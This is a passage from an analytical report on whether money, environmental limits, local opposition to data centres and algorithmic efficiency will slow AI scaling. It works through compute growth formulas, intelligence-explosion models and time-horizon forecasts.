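Leading developers face an even harder version of this problem. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. Once the leading companies have most of the world's chips, growth at that rate would require total spending on AI hardware to more than double every year, even though each dollar buys more computing power over time.

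### What remains when spending stops rising

The amount of new computing power that companies buy each year depends on how much they spend and on how much a dollar buys:

growth in new compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. With spending growing by 70 percent, this gives 1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5, which matches the measured growth in the computing power of new chips. The formula also gives the growth that would remain if spending slowed:

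| Growth in spending per year | Growth in new compute per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent, the recent trend | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| 23 percent, in line with operating cash | 1.8-fold | 3.8 years |
| None | 1.5-fold | 5.8 years |

If spending stopped rising, companies would still buy about 50 percent more computing power each year than the year before. Spending would have to fall by about a third every year for these annual purchases to stop growing.

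The total stock of chips would grow faster than this at first, because most existing chips are only a year or two old, and each year's purchases would still be large relative to the stock. If purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then levels off, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. A plateau in spending would therefore slow scaling considerably but not end it.

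The figure of 49 percent may be too high for the long run. Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. Epoch AI has elsewhere used a historical rate of about 30 percent. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take almost nine years if spending stayed flat. Servers are also only part of a data centre's cost, and the buildings, transformers and cooling probably improve much more slowly.

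Improvement in chips also depends partly on rising spending. Designing a new generation of chips and building factories for it is expensive, and manufacturers do it because they expect to sell more chips than before. If AI companies stopped buying more hardware for several years, manufacturers would have less reason to improve it, as in Vinge's scenario in which customers stop buying hardware they cannot use. A long slump could therefore reduce both factors in the formula.

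## Climate, water and local opposition to data centres

Developers with the money to build a data centre still need land, water and permission from whoever governs the site, and the electricity a data centre uses usually adds to global warming. The environment could limit AI in several ways. A resource such as water could run out, climate damage could shrink the economies that pay for AI, or governments and local communities could refuse to allow more data centres because of the harm they do.

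### Could a resource run out?

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a study for the United Nations University, estimates the carbon, water and land footprints of the electricity that data centres use. The 2030 projections below come from UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the study's press release. The 2025 figures come from WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* and Insurance Journal (2026). The last column compares each projection with a rounded world total.

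| | 2025 | 2030 | Share of the world total in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 448 terawatt-hours | 945 terawatt-hours | Almost 3% of projected use |
| Carbon dioxide | 189 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes | About 1% of today's fossil fuel emissions |
| Water | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres | About 0.2% of the fresh water people now withdraw |
| Land | 6,900 km² | 14,500 km² | About 0.01% of all land |
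| Electronic waste from AI | | Up to 2.5 million tonnes | About 4% of all electronic waste in 2022 |

Except for the waste figure, these figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and run websites. AI accounts for about 40 percent of the electricity that data centres are projected to use in 2030.

The emissions depend on the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour. The study's totals for 2025 and 2030 both work out at about 0.42 kilograms, so the projection seems to assume that electricity will get no cleaner. At that intensity, 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 would release

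10^12 kWh × 0.42 kg/kWh = 420 million tonnes

The world will probably use about 33,000 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, so data centres would use 3 percent of it. They would cause 1.1 percent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, if these stay at about 38 billion tonnes a year, and 0.7 percent of all greenhouse gas emissions. If all their electricity came from coal, which emits roughly 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, their share of fossil fuel emissions would be about 2.6 percent.

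The world now uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Data centres would reach that amount from 1,000 terawatt-hours after

log₂(30,000 / 1,000) ≈ 4.9 doublings

At one doubling every five years, this would take until the mid-2050s. The date is illustrative, and growth would probably stop much earlier for lack of money. Using 30,000 terawatt-hours a year means running about 3,400 gigawatts of data centres continuously. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $130 trillion to build. If servers make up 65 percent of that and last six years, replacing them would cost about $14 trillion a year, more than a tenth of current world output.

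Aczel told the radio station CJWW that the water figure covers only the water used to generate data centres' electricity, not the water used to cool them, although The Maritime Executive describes it as water that data centres use. Even if cooling doubled the total, it would stay below half a percent of the fresh water that people withdraw. Much of the total also depends on the type of power station. According to UNRIC, replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 70 percent on average, but increases its water footprint more than thirtyfold and its land footprint a hundredfold.

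Global figures for electricity and water use don't show local shortages. Data centres used 21 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban households, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. In Querétaro, Mexico, data centres draw on water supplies during long droughts. In Uruguay, a company planned a water-intensive data centre in 2023, the year a drought emptied Montevideo's reservoirs and made the tap water unsafe to drink. These places have good reasons to refuse a data centre, but the developer can then look for a site with more water and a stronger grid.

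Minerals are unlikely to run out either. If data centres need 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, 100 gigawatts of new capacity would need 3 million tonnes, about an eighth of what the world's mines produce in a year. A shortage is more likely to come from politics than from geology, because a few countries refine most of some minerals. China, for example, produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium, which some chips need. Damage from mining is more certain than a shortage. Physics World reports that extracting minerals for AI hardware pollutes the environment and depletes water, even in poor regions that have no data centres.

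### The climate argument against the race to AGI

Hattiangadi and colleagues think that the race to build AGI could bring catastrophic and irreversible climate change closer. They expect fossil fuels to meet most of AI's additional demand for energy, because low-carbon power is arriving late. They cite United Nations projections that warming will pass 1.5 degrees Celsius and could reach 2.8 degrees by the end of the century. They write that the world must cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18 percent before 2030 to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. Some AI executives hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis, but Hattiangadi and colleagues see little reason to think that anyone can build it in time.

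One reply is that data centres cause only a small share of emissions. AI is projected to use about 1.2 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, or about a quarter of a percent of all the energy people use, since electricity supplies roughly a fifth of that energy. Hattiangadi and colleagues, citing the United Nations University, write that AI's energy demand will reach 3 percent of global consumption by then, but that figure is the share of electricity used by all data centres.

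An 18 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions is about 10 billion tonnes a year. Emissions from data centres will grow by about 210 million tonnes between 2025 and 2030, which makes the necessary cut about 2 percent larger. At the 2030 level, data centres would emit 4.2 billion tonnes in ten years, as much as the world now emits from fossil fuels in 40 days. If a climate tipping point depends on the total carbon dioxide people have released, those ten years of emissions would bring it forward by about six weeks.

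The reply that data centres produce a small share of emissions has limits, because almost every industry can say the same, and few others expect to double their emissions in five years when the world needs to reduce them. Five more doublings after 2030, without cleaner electricity, would bring data centres' emissions to about 13 billion tonnes a year, a third of today's total from fossil fuels. The argument of Hattiangadi and colleagues therefore depends much more on what happens after 2030 than on the projections for that year.

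Another reply is that AI may cut emissions elsewhere. A cut of only about 1.1 percent in the rest of the world's fossil fuel emissions would offset 420 million tonnes. This is plausible, since better control of power grids, factories and heating could save a lot of fuel. Insurance Journal mentions that AI could boost efficiency, but a possible saving is much weaker evidence than the measured growth in electricity use. Some of the savings may also disappear, because people tend to use more of something when it gets cheaper. The United Nations University study warns that more efficient AI models attract more use in the same way. AI could also make it cheaper to find oil, as well as to run wind farms.

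Hattiangadi and colleagues are surely right that AGI will not deliver the emissions cuts needed by 2030. Even if it arrived tomorrow, people would have to build the power stations, power lines and factories it called for. But climate change has no single date after which help is useless. An AGI that arrived in 2045 and made it much cheaper to remove carbon dioxide from the air could still prevent a lot of warming, though it might be too late to save an ice sheet.

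Climate change would prevent AGI only if it stopped the research or the spending behind it. Racing towards AGI in a warming world may be reckless, but people often finish reckless projects, so these concerns do not show that AGI will fail to arrive.

Gradual climate damage probably won't stop AI development. Suppose climate change makes the world economy 20 percent smaller in 2100 than it would otherwise have been. Over 75 years, that reduces annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points. An economy that would have grown 2.5 percent a year, to more than six times its starting size, would still grow to about five times that size. The loss would be enormous, but there would still be plenty of money for computers.

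A sudden disaster is a more serious threat, for example if several harvests failed in the same year and governments fell or went to war. In the simple model of Bostrom's two conditions, if climate change doubled the yearly risk that research ends for good from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, the chance that AGI ever arrives would fall from about 86 to about 79 percent. The added risk matters most if AGI is still many decades away, because the worst climate damage would probably come in the second half of the century.

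### Why communities object

People who live near a proposed data centre worry about noise, dirty air from generators, local water and especially their electricity bills, whether or not they think the planet is running out of resources.

When a utility builds new lines and substations for a data centre, it can charge the developer or spread the cost over all its customers. If an upgrade costs $100 million a year and the utility has 2 million customers, spreading the cost adds $50 a year to the average bill. A resident quoted in Fortune (2026) complained that the bill for such improvements "doesn't go to the developer". Bills could also fall if the data centre pays for its own connection and contributes to the cost of the existing grid. Much of the dispute is therefore about how regulators divide the costs, which is easier to change than a water shortage in a desert.

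In a September 2025 poll reported by Fortune (2025), only 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026.

### Moratoria and votes in 2025 and 2026

American communities passed more than 300 bans and moratoria on data centres between 2023 and June 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). Most of these measures date from 2026. A moratorium is a temporary halt, usually to give officials time to write rules.

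In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. It stopped issuing certain environmental permits to those that can use 50 megawatts or more, when developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters. Governor Kathy Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but another law firm, Foley (2026), notes that the order sets no deadline. A developer could avoid the order by building 49-megawatt sites, but a 6-gigawatt training run would need more than 120 of them. Maine nearly acted first, but its governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to MultiState.

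Texas matters more to the industry. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". By August 2026 he had stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until they supplied information for an audit of their electricity use, water use and tax breaks. In September, ahead of a November election, he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, had warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

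The pause did not fully stop permitting. Two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after Abbott announced it, according to Baddour's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026). Regulators resumed reviewing permits in November, according to Foxhall's *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (2026). But Abbott lost the election, and Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) reports that the winner, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium in January 2027.

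Voters have been even less receptive to data centres than governors have. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Americans voted on 47 local measures about data centres in 2026 and chose tighter controls in 46 of them. In Monterey Park, California, 86 percent voted for a ban. That vote stopped at least one project that was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

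Local bans often restrict less than they seem to. Boise, Idaho, banned new "mega data centers" in November, when nobody had applied to build one. Memphis, home of Colossus 2, adopted only a 135-day pause after its council split 6–6 over an 18-month one. A September vote in Loudoun County may matter more because it affects the Northern Virginia hub. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports in a headline that the county voted to pause new applications.

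### How much building the refusals have stopped

Local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data centre projects in 2025, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Headlines listed in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) put the figure from its next report at $68 billion.

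These totals combine projects that local opposition has stopped with projects that are only late. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) counts only the cancellations for the third quarter. Opponents stopped 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier, representing about $64 billion in lost investment. Local governments formally refused seven and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $64 billion would pay for less than 2 gigawatts, or about 5 if the announced investments exclude servers.

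The research firm SemiAnalysis checked the moratoria project by project. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, developers plan about 21 gigawatts of capacity in the affected areas, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, are likely to be late. That is about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027. Most of the moratoria don't cover the planned sites or the permits the projects need, or they expire before they can delay anything. The audit excludes the Texas permit pause, which could have delayed much more capacity had it lasted.

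The audit is good evidence that local opposition is not stopping AI now, but weaker evidence that it won't at the end of the decade. Most sites opening in 2027 already had their permits when the backlash began. A very large data centre takes two to three years to build, so the refusals of 2026 and 2027 will mainly affect capacity planned for 2028 to 2030, when a single training run may need several gigawatts.

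Developers can apply in many places at once. If each community has an 80 percent chance of refusing and decides independently, the chance that ten communities all refuse is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. With 20 applications, it is about 1 percent. Local opposition alone will therefore mostly move and delay projects. TechRadar reports that AI companies have also begun to sue.

A state or national moratorium, unlike a local refusal, would block data centres in many communities at once. McLaren's page links to a report that some leading Democrats in the incoming House of Representatives want a national one. The Trump administration supports building more AI infrastructure, so such a law would probably face a veto until at least January 2029. A national moratorium would matter far beyond the United States, since the country and China together have more than 90 percent of the world's specialised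 AI cloud capacity, according to UNRIC. Some companies would move to other countries, but they would need new grid connections and power stations there, which take years to build.

Refusal to allow new data centres is therefore the environmental limit most likely to slow AI, perhaps from about 2028. It would prevent AGI only if it were almost universal and lasted for decades. Even then, a ban on new buildings might not be enough, because owners could still replace the chips in existing data centres. If chips continue to do about 28 percent more work per watt each year, data centres using no more electricity than today would have ten times their present computing power after about nine years.

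## Efficiency gains and automated research as substitutes for resources

Developers can use a better training method on chips they already have, without new building permits or grid connections. If methods improved fast enough, AI could keep advancing even after the supply of electricity, chips and money stopped growing.

### Thirty years on 20 watts

The human brain suggests that present methods could be much more energy-efficient. At 20 watts, it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used almost 9,000 times as much.

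Computation is harder to compare, because brains don't work in FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating an equivalent. According to a summary by the report's publisher, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. Plausible figures run from about 10^13 to 10^17, and Carlsmith left a small chance that even 10^21 would be too little.

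Thirty years last about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at the central estimate a 30-year-old's brain has performed

10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much computation. Even if the brain performed 10^17 FLOP per second, its total would be 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's. At 10^21 FLOP per second, its total would be 10^30 FLOP, five times the largest training run that the trend implies for 2030.

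Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second could perform 10^24 operations in three days. If the central estimate is roughly right, developers already have far more computing power than a learner as efficient as a person would need, but they lack the method. This is a good argument against the claim that a shortage of chips or electricity must make AGI impossible.

The comparison leaves out what evolution contributed, but a child inherits little information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up more than a thousand times as much space. A child therefore inherits something more like a way of learning than a store of knowledge.

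But a short recipe can be very hard to find. If engineers had to test a million recipes, each for the equivalent of a 30-year life, they would need 10^30 FLOP. Nobody knows how many they would have to test, or how much they could learn from quicker trials.

### The physical limits of chips

An H100 performs about 3 trillion eight-bit operations per joule at its peak. The brain performs about 50 trillion, by Carlsmith's central estimate. The gap is closer to a hundredfold in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed and data centres also need power for cooling and networks.

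Thermodynamics sets the ultimate limit for ordinary computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules

of heat at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. If one operation erases 1,000 bits, this allows about 3.5 × 10^17 operations per joule, more than 100,000 times what an H100 achieves.

Conventional chips will stop improving long before that, because transistors need much more energy to switch reliably and signals lose energy in the wires. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. If efficiency keeps rising 28 percent a year, chips will reach that limit in the mid-2040s. Designs that avoid erasing bits could in principle be more efficient, but nobody has built a competitive one.

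Chips can also become more useful without performing more operations. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes largely from newer chips, which have improved more at running agents than in arithmetic speed. This gap will probably shrink once those chips have replaced the old ones. For now, counting only FLOP underestimates how much work AI agents can do, including AI research.

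### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much training compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

GPT-2 is a poor yardstick for today's models, so most estimates use a less direct method. Researchers estimate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone, then attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods. Errors in the compute figures therefore distort the estimate for methods, and developers have published little about their compute since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency gains of threefold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict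 text, and between 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all training stages combined.

Effective compute combines the two sources of progress:

effective compute = A × T

where A is the efficiency of the methods and T is training compute. Epoch AI puts the growth of T at about fivefold a year since 2020. If A triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold. If T then stopped growing, only the tripling would remain.

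If the supply of computing power stopped growing, AI could keep improving at roughly half its present rate, provided that methods kept improving as fast as before. A model's score on broad capability indexes rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in methods. If computing power now grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, holding computing power fixed would cut the pace of progress to ln 3 / ln 15, or 41 percent of its present rate. If methods improve tenfold a year, the pace would fall to ln 10 / ln 50, or 59 percent.

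That is a big proviso. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining methods had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, brings large gains at high compute and small ones at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability C is

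C = min(A, T) × T

If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 40 to 100 increases C from 4,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 does not increase C any more, because the better methods need more compute.

They also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit the compute they had. Nobody can test this while compute is still growing fivefold a year.

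### When AI does the research

AI now does a growing share of the research that produces better methods. This creates a feedback loop, because better methods make AI systems cheaper to run or more capable, and those systems then do more research. A developer can start using a new model for research within days, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million given the uncertainty. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate divides the number of tokens OpenAI's chips could produce in a day, about 10^13, by the number that models used in up to eight hours of work on a benchmark of AI research tasks, about 500,000. It assumes that a model as good as an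 expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models do.

A common economic model describes what such a workforce could achieve:

g = c × R^λ / A^β

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here g is the growth rate of A, and c is a constant. R is research effort, which combines human or artificial labour L with the computing power K used for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress gets when effort increases, and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. The number ρ determines how easily labour can replace compute. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

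Suppose that labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same:

| σ | Research effort grows | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (labour can fully replace compute) | 50-fold | None |
| 2 | 30-fold | None |
| 1 | 10-fold | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 (every idea needs a fixed amount of compute) | Not at all | No growth |

If σ is 1 or more, enough automated researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, adding researchers soon yields little further progress, just as a hundred extra bakers would add little to the output of a bakery with one oven.

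Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. If a company can easily substitute compute for labour, it should shift its spending strongly towards compute when compute gets cheaper relative to salaries. In their baseline result, labour and compute are strong substitutes. But if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, compute may remain a bottleneck however much labour there is. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

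The companies' behaviour suggests that experiments matter a lot. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI. But scaling laws already let researchers use tests on small models to predict how some ideas will work in large ones, and better predictions would save more compute. If the largest training runs stopped growing, full-scale experiments would also stop needing more compute. However, automated researchers need chips too, so a developer with a fixed supply has to choose between running more of them and running more experiments.

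### The case for rapid acceleration

The paper by Chan and colleagues is more cautious than the criticism by Hattiangadi and colleagues suggests. Chan and colleagues write that AI may automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 if recent trends continue, and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

Their argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less, assumes that research is fully automated. Research labour then grows in proportion to A, the efficiency of the methods, because doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. If the model leaves out compute for experiments, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less.

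Historical data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the one before (2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.76). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress would then be ten times as fast as at the start.

This result is very sensitive to r. If β is 1 and λ is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, and nine doublings take more than six years. Two of the three areas have 90 percent intervals that include values of r below 1, so the data are compatible with either outcome. Even in the slower case, nine doublings would improve methods about 500-fold without any new chips.

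The value of 1.40 for λ also looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers often duplicate one another's work. A likely reason, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. If compute stopped growing, r would be lower.

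Tasks that AI cannot take over would limit how much it could speed up research. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves, without ever reaching zero. If people's share fell from a tenth to a twentieth, the limit would rise from ten times to twenty.

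Some delays don't depend on labour. A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers won't finish it sooner on the same chips. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues reach a more sceptical conclusion about the present. They ask whether AI progress would speed up by itself if human labour and compute stopped growing, and derive this condition:

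(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 6.5 reflects how much better methods raise that score: a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The return to research is the growth of A divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, so the return is 1. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

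The gains so far fall short of that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly help engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even if this is accurate, productivity rose by a factor of only 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain an acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

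Their threshold depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, the same formula puts the threshold at about 7 percent, which the loop has already passed. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation helps identify what companies should measure, but public data are not enough to settle the question.

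### What happened inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal figures at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

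The estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The report also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, according to Globaia.

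Progress can speed up without automated research. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, apparently because people had developed models that reason at length before answering.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

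labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Quadrupling labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and compute makes it four times as fast. After allowing for such an increase in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that does not rule out growth in compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would remove much, but not all, of the acceleration.

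In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same report. To double overall progress without extra compute, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to this estimate.

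Such reports deserve some suspicion because people in an earlier experiment overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average, as METR (2026) notes in its survey of technical workers. Counting code avoids relying on people's estimates but doesn't measure the code's quality. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers' output at least doubled if the new code is as good as the old, though others at METR disagree.

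### What automated researchers do well

Anthropic has also tested AI on alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In an April 2026 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, automated researchers worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. Chan and colleagues cite the study as a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions than human experts. The study is good evidence that AI can do more than write code for other people's ideas. But the problem suits automation, because a researcher can score each attempt by how much of the gap between the two models it closes.

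Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The remaining work may be harder to automate. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, the models recycled existing ideas.

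Whether faster research leads to AGI depends on what it improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most jobs require. Only the narrow ones are needed for AI to keep speeding up AI research. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving its own benchmark scores while making slow progress at tasks that are hard to score, such as biology research, which has to wait for cells to grow.

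Progress on narrow tasks could also lead to more general abilities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to optimise benchmarks might discover how to learn from very little data and update its weights while in use. These are two of the abilities that sceptics say current methods lack, and they would bring machines closer to the brain's efficiency.

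## How forecasts change when computing power grows more slowly

A shortage of chips, electricity or money changes a forecast by slowing the growth of computing power. To work out the delay in years, a forecaster needs a measure of what AI can do and a rule relating it to computing power. The most explicit attempt uses the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much sooner than a person would. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

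### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

H = c × (A × T)^γ

Here H is the horizon, A the efficiency of the methods, T the training compute and c a constant. The exponent γ determines how much the horizon gains from extra compute. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so

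growth of H = γ × (growth of A + growth of T)

These are rates of exponential growth, so doubling every year is half the rate of quadrupling every year.

For progress in methods, they use the economists' model in which ideas get harder to find, with the compute for experiments, E, as the only input:

growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

where k is a constant. If E grows steadily, this fraction settles down. When E^λ grows faster than A^β, methods improve faster, which makes A^β grow faster too, until the two keep pace with each other. From then on,

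growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so that T and E both grow at the same rate g. Putting the pieces together gives

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The horizon's growth rate is a constant multiple of g, the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows at half the rate, the horizon also grows at half the rate. With γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, the constant is 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon then grows 3.4-fold a year, close to what METR measured.

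The equations hold only if γ stays constant as compute increases. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family differ greatly in size but share training methods, so A is fixed and only T changes. If γ is constant, plotting the horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a rising straight line.

A single slope nearly fit the results, accounting for 91 percent of the variation within groups and 95 percent after an adjustment for models that had too little data for their size. The evidence is still thin, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

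### Why distant milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their estimate of future compute on OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, which implies slower growth from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80 percent success rate on these tasks would come seven years later than the old trend suggests.

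The delay is longer at 80 percent because that milestone was further away, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after growth slows. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone originally expected one year later arrives one year late, and one expected four years later arrives four years late. AGI is presumably harder than a one-month software task, so a slowdown would delay it by more.

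When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for the flattening among the largest models by allowing γ to fall as compute increases, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

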